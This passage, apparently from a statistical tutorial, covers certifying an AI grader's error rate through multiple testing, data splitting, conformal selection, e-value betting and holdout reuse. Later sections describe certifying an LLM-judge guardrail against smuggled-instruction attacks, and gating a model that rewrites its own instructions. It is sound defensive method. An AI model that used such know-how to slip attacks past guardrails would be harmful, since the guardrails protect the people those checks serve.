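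Bacellar's corrected rule therefore does not assume that the rate falls. It looks for a threshold by binary search and divides δ by the number of steps. For 500 scores it divides δ by nine, a much milder correction than dividing by 500. This correction is too mild for a strict union bound, which would have to include every threshold the search might have visited, because the labels decide which thresholds it visits after the first. The rule still missed its target no more often than allowed in practice, as reported earlier.

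### Several requirements at once

Suppose the company requires false approvals to be at most 5% of all answers, in addition to an error rate of at most 10%. A candidate is now bad if it breaks either limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each requirement and use the largest. If a candidate breaks one of the limits, the largest p-value can be small only if the p-value for that limit is small, and the test for that limit already bounds the chance of this. The company therefore does not have to divide δ again for the second requirement.

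The stricter requirement can still determine whether any grader passes. With 100 answers and the full 5% level, a grader would pass if it made at most 4 errors, including at most 1 false approval. At the Bonferroni level of 0.25%, no grader could pass, because even zero false approvals give a p-value of 0.6%. The company would need to use fixed-sequence testing or collect more labels.

Several requirements also make it hard to choose an order. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use one part of the labelled cases to find the order and the other part to test it:

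1. On the first part, estimate every risk and every cost for each candidate.
2. Discard any candidate that another one beats on all counts. Those that remain form the Pareto frontier, where improving one measure means giving up some of another.
3. Sort the frontier by p-value, still using only the first part, with the candidates most likely to pass at the front.
4. Run fixed-sequence testing on the second part, and choose the cheapest candidate among those that pass.

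They tried this on a language model that could save computation by dropping words from the input, stopping before the last layer, and switching off some of its attention heads. With 18 to 20 settings for each method, there were 6,480 combinations. They aimed to save as much computation as possible while limiting the loss of accuracy, with δ set to 10%.

On all five text-classification tasks and at every limit tested, Pareto testing found combinations of settings that needed less computation than those found by the other valid methods. One of those methods also learned its testing order from separate labels, but it sorted all the combinations by p-value alone and used up tests on combinations that were about equally accurate and differed only in computation. Two methods without a correction chose the combination that needed the least computation among those that seemed to meet the limit, and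 they exceeded the limit more often than the permitted 10% of the time.

The gain depends on the order in which candidates are tested. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026), which applies Pareto testing to locating several sound sources, notes that a good order is hard to find when the list is long and has no obvious structure. If the first part of the labels is small, its estimates may put a bad candidate near the front, and testing will stop there. The user then misses good candidates later in the list, but the guarantee still holds.

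The guarantee covers only the requirements that have a limit. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues treat the amount of computation as a free objective, which the method is designed to reduce without guaranteeing any limit. It selects the certified setting that used the least computation on the test cases, so the estimate of that setting's computation is subject to the winner's curse. A company that needs a guaranteed limit on computation has to declare it as another requirement and test it with the rest.

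## Tuning on some labels and certifying on others

Pareto testing uses one part of the labels to order the candidates and the other part to test them. More simply, the company can tune on one part of its labels, freeze the grader it likes best, and test that grader once on the rest.

### One frozen grader, one test

1. Before anyone sees the labels, a fixed rule assigns 50 of the 100 marked answers to a tuning set and the other 50 to a certification set.
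2. The company does whatever it likes with the tuning set. It can read the errors, write new prompts and compare thousands of thresholds.
3. It writes down one complete grader and changes nothing afterwards.
4. It opens the 50 certification labels and runs the exact binomial test at the full δ of 5%. The grader passes with at most 1 error, which a grader with a true error rate of 10% manages 3.4% of the time.

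The number of candidates doesn't matter because only one grader is tested on the certification labels. For any fixed set of tuning labels, the frozen grader is one particular program, and the 50 certification answers are independent draws that had no influence on it. If its true error rate is above 10%, it passes less than 3.4% of the time. This bound holds for every grader that tuning could have produced, so it also holds on average over the tuning labels, and there is no need to divide δ by 20.

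In May 2026, Wu and colleagues turned this argument into a procedure for conformal prediction. The procedure uses the tuning set to choose the score function and its settings. Each candidate gets a provisional threshold, used only to rank it. The procedure then discards that threshold and computes a new one from the calibration set. The list of candidates may be infinite. The proof requires that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable given the other data, and that the choice of candidate use no calibration data. The procedure guarantees average coverage, without a δ, so a company that wants a δ still needs the binomial test.

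With the last step, coverage on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, averaged 80.1% against a target of 80%. When the researchers instead kept a threshold from the tuning set, coverage averaged 79.1%.

### Splitting compared with correction

Suppose one of the company's 20 candidates has a true error rate of 3%, well within the limit.

| Method | Labels in the test | Errors allowed | Chance that the 3% grader passes |
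|---|---|---|---|
| Split, if tuning picked this grader | 50 | 1 | 56% |
| Bonferroni with 20 candidates | 100 | 2 | 42% |
| Fixed sequence, if this grader comes first | 100 | 4 | 82% |

The 56% for splitting assumes that tuning has already found the 3% grader. If the other 19 candidates have a true error rate of 10%, all errors are independent, and the company breaks ties at random, it will pick the 3% grader only 51% of the time with 50 tuning labels. The chance that this grader is both picked and certified is 29%, compared with 42% under Bonferroni. No other way of dividing the 100 labels raises that chance to 42%.

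| Tuning labels | Certification labels | Errors allowed | Tuning picks the 3% grader | It then passes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 29 | 0 | 66% | 41% | 27% |
| 54 | 46 | 1 | 55% | 60% | 33% |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 51% | 56% | 29% |
| 39 | 61 | 2 | 42% | 72% | 30% |
| 24 | 76 | 3 | 26% | 81% | 21% |

An even split wastes four labels, because 46 certification labels also allow one error.

So with a short list of very different candidates and no other labels, the company should use Bonferroni. Splitting does better in other situations. If all 20 graders have a 3% error rate and make the same mistakes, it doesn't matter which one tuning picks. Splitting evenly then certifies a grader 56% of the time and Bonferroni still only 42%. (If their errors were independent, Bonferroni would almost certainly certify at least one.)

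Splitting also works better when the list of candidates is long. With 26 to 155 candidates, Bonferroni allows only 1 error in 100, and the 3% grader passes 19% of the time. Above 1,882 candidates, no grader can pass, even with no errors. The split test stays the same however long the list is. It also covers graders that the company thinks of halfway through tuning, which no correction for a declared list can do.

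Fixed-sequence testing gives the best chance of certifying the 3% grader, but only if the graders are tested in a good order. If a grader with a 10% error rate is tested just before the 3% grader and their errors are independent, the chance of certifying the 3% grader falls from 82% to 2%.

The company's best option is to use its 300 older marked answers for tuning. Under the same assumptions, it would almost always pick the 3% grader with 300 labels. It could then test that grader on all 100 new answers, with an 82% chance of passing. The older answers don't have to come from the same population as the new ones. If they are a poor match, the company may pick a worse grader, but the test is still valid.

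### How many labels to tune on

*On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between using more data to fit a model, which makes the predictions more accurate, and using more to calibrate it, which makes the coverage more accurate.

Wu and colleagues tested different ways of dividing about 3,000 ImageNet-A labels between tuning and calibration, with 16 candidates to choose from. As the tuning share rose from 20% to 80%, average coverage stayed between 80.0% and 80.3%, and the average prediction set held about 25 of the 198 possible labels. With 20% for tuning, the most frequently chosen candidate was selected in only 32% of random splits, compared with 46% to 52% for larger shares. The largest prediction sets varied about twice as much from split to split when only 20% of the labels were left for calibration. The researchers recommend adding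 tuning labels until the choice of candidate becomes stable and using the rest for calibration.

Their experiment also suggests that there was little to gain from the search. Choosing among the 16 candidates gave sets averaging 25.3 labels, while a single candidate fixed in advance gave 25.0. A method that guarantees its coverage with 95% confidence averaged 26.5, but its guarantee is stronger and so requires larger sets.

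### Including the new case in the choice

Conformal prediction also allows a choice among candidates without setting any labels aside. When only the calibration cases affect the choice, the symmetry between them and the new case is lost. Liang and colleagues restore it by letting the new case affect the choice too. Its label is unknown, so their method tries every possible label in turn.

For the company, with 20 score functions and 100 marked answers, the steps for a new answer are:

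1. Suppose that its label is "correct", and add it to the 100 marked answers with that label.
2. For each score function, take the 91st smallest of the 101 scores as the threshold. Choose the function that gives the smallest prediction sets, on average, over all 101 answers.
3. Keep "correct" in the new answer's prediction set if its score under the chosen function is at or below the threshold.
4. Do the same for "wrong".

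When the supposed label is the true one, the choice treats all 101 answers alike, so their scores are exchangeable and the argument about ranks holds again. This assumes only that the cases are exchangeable. The same idea recovered the true label in Chopra's nine-case example.

With two labels and 20 functions, the extra computation is trivial. A numerical outcome has infinitely many possible values, but there is a shortcut when the score is the distance between prediction and outcome. The winner is the model with the narrowest intervals on 100 calibration cases, and half the width of its interval is q, its 91st smallest error. Any other model whose 90th smallest error is at most q counts as a competitor. The prediction set combines the winner's interval with the intervals that extend q either side of each competitor's prediction. This set is hardly wider than one interval if the models agree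 about the new case, but it grows if they disagree.

Liang and colleagues compared the methods on data about protein structures, with 400 candidates, 500 calibration cases and a target of 90%.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and calibrate on the same cases | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| The same, with a correction for 400 candidates | 99.2% | 19.76 |
| Choose on one part, calibrate on the other | 90.2% | 14.44 |
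| Include the new case in the choice | 89.9% | 14.18 |

The best single candidate, which nobody could have identified beforehand, had an average width of 14.01. Including the new case came close to that, but splitting was only about 2% wider, so 500 labels were enough for splitting to add little width. The correction added much more. In simulations with 100 calibration cases, it gave intervals of infinite width even for two candidates.

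An earlier method applies the same principle to early stopping, which means saving a neural network at intervals during training and keeping the version that does best on held-out data. Conformal prediction would normally need a third set of data for calibration. Liang, Zhou and Sesia (2023), in *Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping*, used one held-out set both to choose the version and to calibrate, by adding each new case to the set before making the choice. This takes only storage and some extra arithmetic for each new case, with no retraining. They estimated that 100 saved versions of a standard image network would take up about 10 GB, which then cost less than $0.25 a month to store.

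On CIFAR-10, the method could train on 75% of the data, compared with 50% for a three-way split, and it produced smaller prediction sets. In a related outlier-detection test on the same images, reusing the held-out set without correction worked about as well, but without a guarantee.

These methods would not give the company the certificate it wants. They guarantee coverage only on average, with no δ. The chosen score function can also differ from one new answer to the next, or even between the two labels of one answer, so there is no single frozen grader whose error rate the company could certify.

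### Choosing at random within limits

The best candidate can depend on the case. For example, one model may be accurate on science questions and another on history. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) allows a separate choice for each new case, but makes that choice partly random.

Suppose the company gives each of its 20 candidates a starting probability of 5%. For each new answer it computes all 20 prediction sets and picks one at random. It may favour small sets, but it may not raise any candidate's probability above a fixed multiple of 5%. With a multiple of 2, the limit is 10%, so it gets the smallest average set size by picking evenly among the ten smallest sets.

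The chance that it picks a given candidate and that candidate's set misses the truth is then at most 10% times the candidate's miss rate. Over 20 candidates, these chances add up to at most twice the individual miss rate, so each set needs 95% coverage for the chosen one to have 90%. If the multiple were 20 instead of 2, the company could always take the smallest set, but each set would need 99.5% coverage, which is the Bonferroni correction again. With only 100 calibration cases, a set with guaranteed coverage of 99.5% has to contain every label.

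The proof assumes only that each candidate's set has its promised coverage, and the candidates may be related in any way. But the method must start with wider sets, and its randomness means that two people with identical cases can get different answers. A version without the randomness doubles the bound on the miss rate again. In the experiments by Hegazy and colleagues, the random methods covered more than the 90% target and gave wider intervals than their competitors on one of three real datasets. A variant that recalibrates after the choice gave the narrowest intervals, but it needs separate labels for making the choice.

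### Leaks between the two parts

Dividing the labels only helps if the certification set really had no influence on the grader. The most obvious leak is a case that appears in both parts, perhaps with a few words changed. Suppose half of the 50 certification answers are near-copies of tuning answers, and the grader gets all of these right because the company fixed its mistakes on the originals. On new answers it is wrong 10% of the time. Only 25 answers can now produce an error, so it passes 27% of the time instead of 3.4%. (If new answers contained just as many near-copies, the test would be fair, but duplicates usually come from the way people collected the data.)

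Cases from the same source are harder to spot. If all 100 answers concern articles from a few websites, tuning can fit patterns specific to those sites. A random split supports a claim about new answers from the same sites, but not from other sites. To make the broader claim, the company has to put all of a site's answers on the same side of the split, and the number of sites limits the evidence. Suppose the 50 certification answers come from ten sites, five from each, and the grader gets either all of a site's answers right or all of them wrong. If it fails on 10% of sites, it has a 35% chance of making no errors on the 50 answers. The binomial test assumes that these answers are independent, but there are effectively only ten independent answers.

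Labels can also leak through work done before the split. Suppose the company compares 20 prompts on all 100 answers, keeps the best one, then splits the answers and tests it on 50 of them. If all 20 graders have a 10% error rate and err independently, the winner passes 24% of the time. The test is correct, but its labels have already helped to choose the grader. Any step that uses labels, such as selecting features or fitting a regression, has to come after the split and use only the tuning part. Steps that use no labels, such as rescaling answer lengths, usually do far less harm, but fitting them on the tuning part too takes no extra work.

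Some researchers accept a leak of this kind to save data. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) trained one component of its method on the calibration cases. It recommends a strict split because the component is complex, although splitting hardly changed its results. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues also chose SpeedCP's two smoothing settings on the calibration set, and got similar results when they used half of it for tuning and half for calibration. Zeng and colleagues' measurements suggest that tuning so few settings on the calibration set would make little difference.

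### A second attempt

Suppose the frozen grader makes 3 errors in 50 and fails. The company goes back to its tuning set, writes a better grader, and tests it on the same 50 answers. If both graders have a true error rate of 10% and err independently, the chance that one of them passes is

1 − (1 − 0.034)² = 6.6%,

which is over the 5% limit. With five attempts it is 16%, and with 20 it is 50%. The certification set has turned into another tuning set.

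This calculation assumes that the company learned only that the first grader had failed, and did not write the second grader to fix the three errors.

The company could plan for a second attempt by reserving part of δ. Dividing δ equally leaves 2.5% for each attempt, which allows no errors in 50 and cuts the 3% grader's chance of passing the first test from 56% to 22%. An unequal division works better. Allowing one error in the first attempt uses 3.4 of the 5 percentage points, and the remaining 1.6 are enough for three more attempts with no errors allowed, at 0.5 each. Dividing δ among attempts is valid here only if the company learns nothing after each attempt except that it failed. The company could then have written the whole series of graders beforehand, so the union bound applies. Controlled reuse with more feedback requires other methods.

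Splitting the same 100 answers again doesn't provide new data for certification. If a fixed grader makes 10 errors in the 100, about one random split in 130 puts at most one of them in the certification half, so someone who kept reshuffling would eventually get a split that passes.

New labels make the second test valid by itself, even if the company has studied every earlier error. But the chance of certifying at least one bad grader still grows with each attempt. If two bad graders each take one test on 50 fresh answers, the chance that at least one passes is again 6.6%. A company can keep this chance below 5% over any number of attempts by giving the first attempt half of δ, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. With one error allowed each time, the first three attempts would need 54, 62 and 69 new labels, compared with 46 for a single attempt at the full 5%.

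## What can still be claimed when the plan changes after labels are seen

In an earlier example, the company's grader failed with 6 errors in 100 questions, then passed with 4 in 98 after the company dropped two ambiguous ones. The company may have had a good reason to drop them, but it found that reason by reading the labels.

The company can handle this honestly without special statistics by recording the change, its date, what people had seen by then, and the result under the original plan. It can publish both counts and call the second exploratory. Both counts are true, but the usual upper bound of about 9.1% for 4 errors in 98 is no longer proven. To get a certificate, the company can write the new exclusion rule into a new manifest and test the grader on fresh answers.

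The company should also record any changes it makes before anyone working on the grader has seen a label. These changes are harmless, but without a record outsiders can't distinguish them from changes made after someone has seen the labels.

Other methods let the company change its plan in response to the labels and keep a guarantee. Each method sets a rule for how the plan can change, and the proof covers only changes that the rule allows, so the company has to adopt the method before it sees the labels.

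### Betting against a bad grader

The binomial test allows one look at the result. A company that wants to look after every answer, and stop early if the grader is doing well, can use an e-value instead. This is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Here the hypothesis is that the grader's error rate is at least 10%. Farzaneh and Simeone describe how to build an e-value from a series of bets:

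1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. After each new answer, multiply the stake by 1.1 if the grader was right and by 0.1 if it was wrong.
3. Certify the grader if the stake reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when δ is 5%.

If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. At higher error rates the average factor is below 1. At 12%, for example, it is 0.98. When the answers are independent draws, these averages multiply, so a bad grader's expected stake never rises above 1.

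A grader that makes no errors is certified after 32 answers, since 1.1^31 is 19.2 and 1.1^32 is 21.1. Each error divides the stake by 10, and it takes about 24 more correct answers to make up for it. With one error the grader needs 57 answers in all, and with two it needs 82.

The company may stop at any time because nobody can beat a fair game by choosing when to leave. Suppose a bad grader's stake had a 6% chance of ever reaching 20. A gambler who planned to leave at 20 would finish with at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 on average, but the average can't exceed the starting stake of 1. The same argument rules out any chance above 1 in 20. It requires that the stake never go below zero, because debts could otherwise balance the wins. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the test runs, so the company can also continue past 100 answers if it finds the money.

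| True error rate | Passes one binomial test on 100 answers | Stake reaches 20 within 100 answers | Stake reaches 20 after 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 83% | 52% |
| 3% | 82% | 65% | 38% |
| 5% | 44% | 34% | 19% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

A good grader is thus less likely to pass within 100 answers, but it often passes after a third of them. In the earlier example, the company reran the ordinary binomial test after every answer, which gave a grader with a 10% error rate an 11% chance of passing by the hundredth answer. Farzaneh and Simeone note that this chance approaches 100% if the testing continues indefinitely.

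Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove a general version for AI systems that write an answer, score it and revise it until the score is good enough. If each check has at least a 1% chance of giving a misleadingly good score, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one such score in 100 checks is at least 63%. To correct for this, they collect wrong answers that scored well, rank each new score against them, and turn the ranks into bets. The system releases an answer only when the stake reaches its threshold. This limits how often the system releases an answer on tasks it cannot solve, but not the share of released answers that are wrong. The limit holds if the collected failures score at least as well as future ones.

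The result depends on the size of the bet, μ. A correct answer multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.1μ, and an error multiplies it by 1 − 0.9μ. With μ = 1, as in the example, the stake tends to grow only if the true error rate is below about 4%. A grader with a 5% error rate, which is well within the limit, will therefore probably never pass if it doesn't pass early. With μ = 0.5, its stake would tend to reach 20 after roughly 180 answers. With a bet close to the maximum of 1.11, a perfect grader passes after 29 answers, but a single error removes nearly the whole stake. The company can change μ between answers, as long as each bet depends only on earlier answers.

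If the company can't decide between bets, it can split its stake, for example by putting half on μ = 1 and half on μ = 0.7. This is valid because the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other. With this split, a perfect grader would need 36 answers instead of 32.

The same idea gives an adaptive form of Learn then Test, with a separate stake for each candidate on a fixed list. With 20 candidates and δ divided equally, a stake must reach 400. The company can use each new label to test whichever candidate looks most promising. A bad choice wastes labels but doesn't weaken the guarantee. Farzaneh and Simeone tried this on 20 settings for a simulated mobile network. Their adaptive rule tested the uncertified setting with the largest stake three-quarters of the time and a random one otherwise. After about 335 runs, it had certified half as many of the reliable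 settings as purely random testing did in 2,000 runs.

### Choosing the failure probability afterwards

A grader that makes no errors in 100 answers gets the same 5% certificate as one that makes 4. The p-value for the grader with no errors is only 0.003%, but reporting it as δ would understate the chance of a false positive. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an epidemiologist who reports the p-value of a drug trial as her error level, claiming 1% if it is 0.01 and 5% if it is 0.05. If she would do this for any p-value up to 0.10, her chance of a false positive is 10%, whichever level she reports.

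The problem can arise with a choice of only two levels. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) argues that it is likely wherever a field has several standard thresholds. Suppose the company claims δ = 1% if the grader makes at most 3 errors, and δ = 5% if it makes 4. The overall chance of passing a bad grader is still below 5%. But the company chooses the 1% level only after seeing that the grader passes at that level, so every bad grader for which it chooses 1% passes.

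With e-values, the company can choose δ after seeing the labels, but the guarantee is different. A false certificate issued at level δ counts as 1/δ, so one issued at 1% counts as 100 and one issued at 5% counts as 20. Any other outcome counts as zero. The average count is at most 1, however the company picks δ. This is because the company may certify at level δ only if the stake is at least 1/δ, so the count never exceeds the stake, and a bad grader's stake averages at most 1.

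P-values don't have this property. If the company reports the p-value as δ whenever it is below 10%, and the grader's true error rate is 10%, the average count is 4.8.

The next table gives the smallest δ that the company could claim after 100 answers, which is 1 divided by the stake.

| Errors in 100 | P-value | Smallest δ with μ = 1 | Smallest δ with μ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.007% | 0.12% |
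| 1 | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 0.19% | 0.88% | 0.96% |
| 3 | 0.78% | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 2.4% | No evidence | 8.1% |

A certificate that allows δ to be chosen after the labels are seen provides weaker evidence from the same answers. It also limits the expected loss, not the probability of error at the stated level. Chugg and colleagues use the example of an investor who wants to put more money into a drug when the trial evidence is stronger. If the investor never stakes more than the e-value, the expected loss on a useless drug is at most 1 unit. But a δ of 1% chosen afterwards does not mean that the certificate has a 1% chance of being false. If δ is fixed beforehand, the guarantee reduces to the ordinary limit on the probability of error.

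*E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models' answers. Suppose a user sets a tolerance of 10% for letting a wrong answer through, then notices that 1% would have kept the same answers and wants to claim 1%. The paper's method gives each answer a score that the user can compare with any tolerance, even one chosen afterwards. Let r be the rating an automatic checker gives the answer. Each of n calibration questions has a highest-rated wrong answer, and W is the sum of those answers' ratings. The score is (r + W)/((n+1)r). If n, r and W are all 99, the score is 198/9,900, or 2%. A poor checker makes the scores less useful but doesn't affect the guarantee.

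They tested the method on mathematical solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step, and on answers that GPT-4 had rated for qualities such as honesty. They let simulated users lower the tolerance after seeing the scores. With the e-value method, error divided by tolerance averaged at most 1 over 100 random splits of the data. With scores based on p-values, the average exceeded 1 except when the user kept no answers. The e-value method was more cautious, so it could not keep as many of the correct answers when tolerances were capped at 100%.

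Zhu and Simeone's *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* deals with choosing a batch, such as the compounds a drug company takes to the next stage. The user sees a series of possible batches, each with an estimate of the share that will fail, and may pick the one that fills the available places. For the chosen batch, the true share divided by the estimate is at most 1 on average. This implies only approximately that the average true share is no higher than the average estimate.

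### Many questions to one set of labels

Betting works well when the list of graders is fixed and new labels are available. But often all the labels have already been collected, and the company wants to keep rewriting the grader based on how earlier versions performed.

Exact feedback makes this dangerous quickly. Suppose the company writes 100 graders that mark answers by tossing a coin, and learns how often each agrees with the 100 hidden labels. It then flips the marks of every grader that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100. The vote will agree with about 79% of the hidden labels, but with only half of the labels on new answers.

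Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) began the systematic study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. When each question may depend on earlier answers, the number of questions an analyst can safely answer with ordinary averages grows only in proportion to the size of the dataset. They showed that this number can grow exponentially with the size of the dataset if the answers are less direct.

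*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) turned this into a practical algorithm, Thresholdout, for a reusable holdout set:

1. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a grader's error rate.
2. The algorithm computes it on the training set and on the holdout set, and compares the two.
3. If they roughly agree, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed anyway.
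4. If they don't, it returns the holdout average with random noise added, and uses up one unit of a fixed budget.

The comparison in step 3 is noisy too. The noise makes the whole exchange differentially private, so no single holdout case can change the replies much. An analyst who sees only these replies can't fit the next grader closely to the holdout cases. The privacy limit ε is 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ the size of the noise and n the number of holdout cases. With 10,000 cases, noise of 0.01 and a budget of 5, ε is 0.1. With the company's 100 answers, ε would be 10, a limit too weak to be useful.

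*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) introduced *guess-and-check*, whose proof instead counts the possible exchanges between the analyst and the holdout set and applies the union bound to all of them. The simplest case is the earlier rule for repeated attempts, which divides δ among them if the company learns only that each one failed. If each check can have several results, the company's next grader may depend on which result it saw, so the possible graders form a tree, and the union bound has to cover every grader in it.

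| What each check reveals | Possible graders in four attempts | Labels needed if the grader makes no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the grader failed | 4 | 42 |
| One of three results | 40 | 64 |
| The exact number of errors | 5.6 million | 176 |

(These figures use α = 10% and δ = 5%, divided equally.) The company doesn't have to write the tree down, as long as its next move depends only on the results it has seen and on things unrelated to the holdout labels.

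In November 2026, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, applied guess-and-check to a language model that blocks or allows messages according to a written prompt. The aim is to allow as many harmless messages as possible while limiting the share of attacks that get through. In each round, their procedure, CRISP, has another model rewrite up to two earlier prompts, using examples from the training data only. It then checks each new prompt:

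1. Compute an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training data. If it is above the limit α, reject the prompt without touching the holdout attacks.
2. Otherwise, compute the same kind of bound from the holdout attacks. If it is lower than the training bound, release the training bound, so that the search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If it is not lower, release the holdout rate, rounded down to a grid, plus a safety margin, and record a failed check. If no valid grid is left, stop the search.

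Once the training data and the rewriting model's random numbers are fixed, each prompt depends only on the earlier results. Each result is either a success or one of finitely many rounded values. The tree of possible prompts is therefore fixed before the procedure uses the holdout attacks, which only determine the branch it follows. CRISP gives every prompt in the tree a share of δ, and the shares add up to at most δ.

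With δ at 10%, the first check's share is 3.7%, but after ten successful checks, the eleventh's is only 0.03%. At a 10% limit, a prompt would then need at least 77 holdout attacks, with none missed, to pass. If one of the ten checks had failed and released a value from a grid of 21, the minimum would be 141 attacks. The training set must be about as large, because its bound also has to be below the limit.

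Jawad and colleagues compared CRISP with a fixed pool of 20 prompts and a Bonferroni correction, on two datasets of attempts to smuggle instructions to a model. They tested two judge models on each dataset, with limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on the missed-attack rate, which made 12 settings. The fixed pool produced a certified prompt in 8 settings and CRISP in all 12. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on separate test data. They also repeated CRISP on 50 random splits of one dataset. At a 20% limit, it certified a prompt in 49 splits, all within the limit on test data, with an average missed-attack rate of 9%. An average so far below the limit suggests that the bounds are very cautious.

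Feedback did not always help. At the 10% limit on one dataset, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the prompt from the fixed pool allowed 84% of harmless messages, while CRISP's allowed only 58%. CRISP could try up to 41 prompts, compared with 20 for the fixed pool, and wrote them differently, so its 12 out of 12 doesn't show how much reusing the holdout set helped by itself. The certificate doesn't cover attackers who keep trying variations until one gets through.

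### Accepting one version after another

A program that improves itself repeatedly proposes several edited copies of itself, compares them with the current version on a set of tasks, and keeps at most one. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, also from November 2026) presents BranchCert, a method for making these decisions without running every copy on every task. In each round, the method accepts a named candidate, concludes that none is good enough, or runs out of budget before deciding and keeps the current version.

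1. Use results from earlier rounds to predict how each candidate will differ from the current version on each task, and freeze the predictions.
2. Only then put the tasks in random order, with the same order for every candidate.
3. Run the programs in that order and bet on the differences between the predictions and the actual scores. These bets give upper and lower bounds on each candidate's total improvement that hold at every moment.
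4. Stop when the bounds settle the question.

The random order makes the scores seen so far a random sample of the full table, which is why the bets are fair. Bad predictions increase the number of runs needed but don't affect validity. In one test, predictions with the wrong sign on every task raised the number of runs by 5.8%, perfect ones lowered it by 45.2%, and neither led to a wrong decision. The order matters much more, since using a fixed order on a public set of model scores made 20.8% of decisions wrong.

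Each round gets a smaller share of the total error level than the one before, as with repeated attempts on fresh labels. If the total is 5%, the first round gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the eighth 0.05%.

Wang and colleagues recorded six series of eight rounds in which a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, rewrote its own instructions. Each round had eight candidates and 3,000 tasks, half in mathematics and half in general knowledge. A candidate had to gain 2 percentage points in mathematics and lose no more than 2 in general knowledge. They compared several acceptance rules by replaying these rounds in different random orders.

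| Acceptance rule | Share of scores needed | Runs that accepted an unqualified candidate |
|---|---|---|
| BranchCert with predictions | 19.4% | 0% |
| A random subset of about the same size | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| First candidate to win on 3 mathematics tasks | 0.2% | 57.8% |
| First candidate to win on 10 mathematics tasks | 0.6% | 78.6% |

The last two rules are adapted from one used by existing prompt optimisers and also check for losses on a few general-knowledge tasks. In live runs, the three-task rule accepted 22 candidates, 18 of them unqualified, and mathematics accuracy ended slightly below where it started. With the same budget, BranchCert completed 12 rounds to full scoring's 4, and BranchCert ended 5.9 points ahead. That lead comes from only three runs of each method and is barely larger than twice its standard error.

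BranchCert's guarantee covers only the score table, limiting the chance of a decision that the full table would contradict. A program that keeps adapting to the same 3,000 tasks can still overfit them, even if every decision agrees with the full table. The researchers therefore tested the first and last versions from each series on 500 fresh tasks of each kind. Average scores rose by 4.9 points in mathematics (standard error 1.9) and by 0.4 in general knowledge. These results are the evidence that the improvement was real. To certify that each new version has an error rate below 10% on new cases, a company would still need fresh labels or a controlled holdout set.

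### Choices that nobody recorded

None of these methods can repair a choice already made outside the rules. Suppose the grader makes 3 errors in 100 answers. With μ = 1 the final stake is 10.4 and the grader fails, while with μ = 0.7 it is 35.9 and the grader passes. A company that declared μ = 0.7, or an even split between the two values, before seeing the labels has a valid certificate. If it instead tried both values and reported the better result, its certificate would be invalid but would look the same as a valid one.

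Switching methods after a failure has a similar effect. If the company runs the planned binomial test on 100 answers and, when the grader fails, runs the betting test with μ = 1 on the same answers, a grader with a 10% error rate passes one of the two tests 5.8% of the time. Guess-and-check loses its guarantee if an engineer opens the holdout file and reads the errors, because the next prompt can then depend on far more than the released results. BranchCert loses its guarantee if someone adjusts the predictions after seeing scores from the current round.

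A company that has already read its 100 labels can still use them to choose its bet sizes, but it has to start again with a stake of 1 on the next answer whose label nobody working on the grader has seen.

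## Keeping labels hidden and proving which came first

A certificate doesn't show who could read the labels or when the company fixed its plan. The company must therefore keep the labels away from the people and programs that build the grader, and leave evidence that lets outsiders check the order of events.

### Keeping labels out of reach

The safest way to keep labels hidden is to make predictions before the labels exist. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) used a program to predict which medical research topics would grow quickly. A topic counts as a success if its yearly publications triple within three years and reach 100. Gracia sealed six sets of predictions, and the publication counts needed to score them won't be available until early 2029 for five sets and early 2030 for the sixth.

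Nobody can tune on labels like these, but the wait is long and the other data can change in the meantime. When Gracia added routine updates to the database and reran the frozen program for 2025, it returned the same 20 topics but ranked eight of them differently. The company could shorten the wait by freezing its grader in September and having people mark answers that the AI writes in October.

If the labels already exist, someone else can hold them. But the software that runs the test also needs them, and it can pass them on by mistake. Xu and Chen found that the program calling their language model had included each question's reference answer in the prompt, as if the model had already given it. Testing on new questions didn't expose the fault, because every call included the answer. They found it by checking the inputs, comparing prompt lengths and running trivial baselines.

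### Blinded analysis in physics

Physicists often need to examine their data before they know how to analyse it, so they hide the result and leave most of the data visible. In *Search for a Heavy-philic W' Boson using Proton-Proton Collisions* (2025), researchers hid the neural network's output in the two regions of real data where a new particle could appear. They chose the event selection and the network's design and settings using simulated collisions, and looked at the hidden output last.

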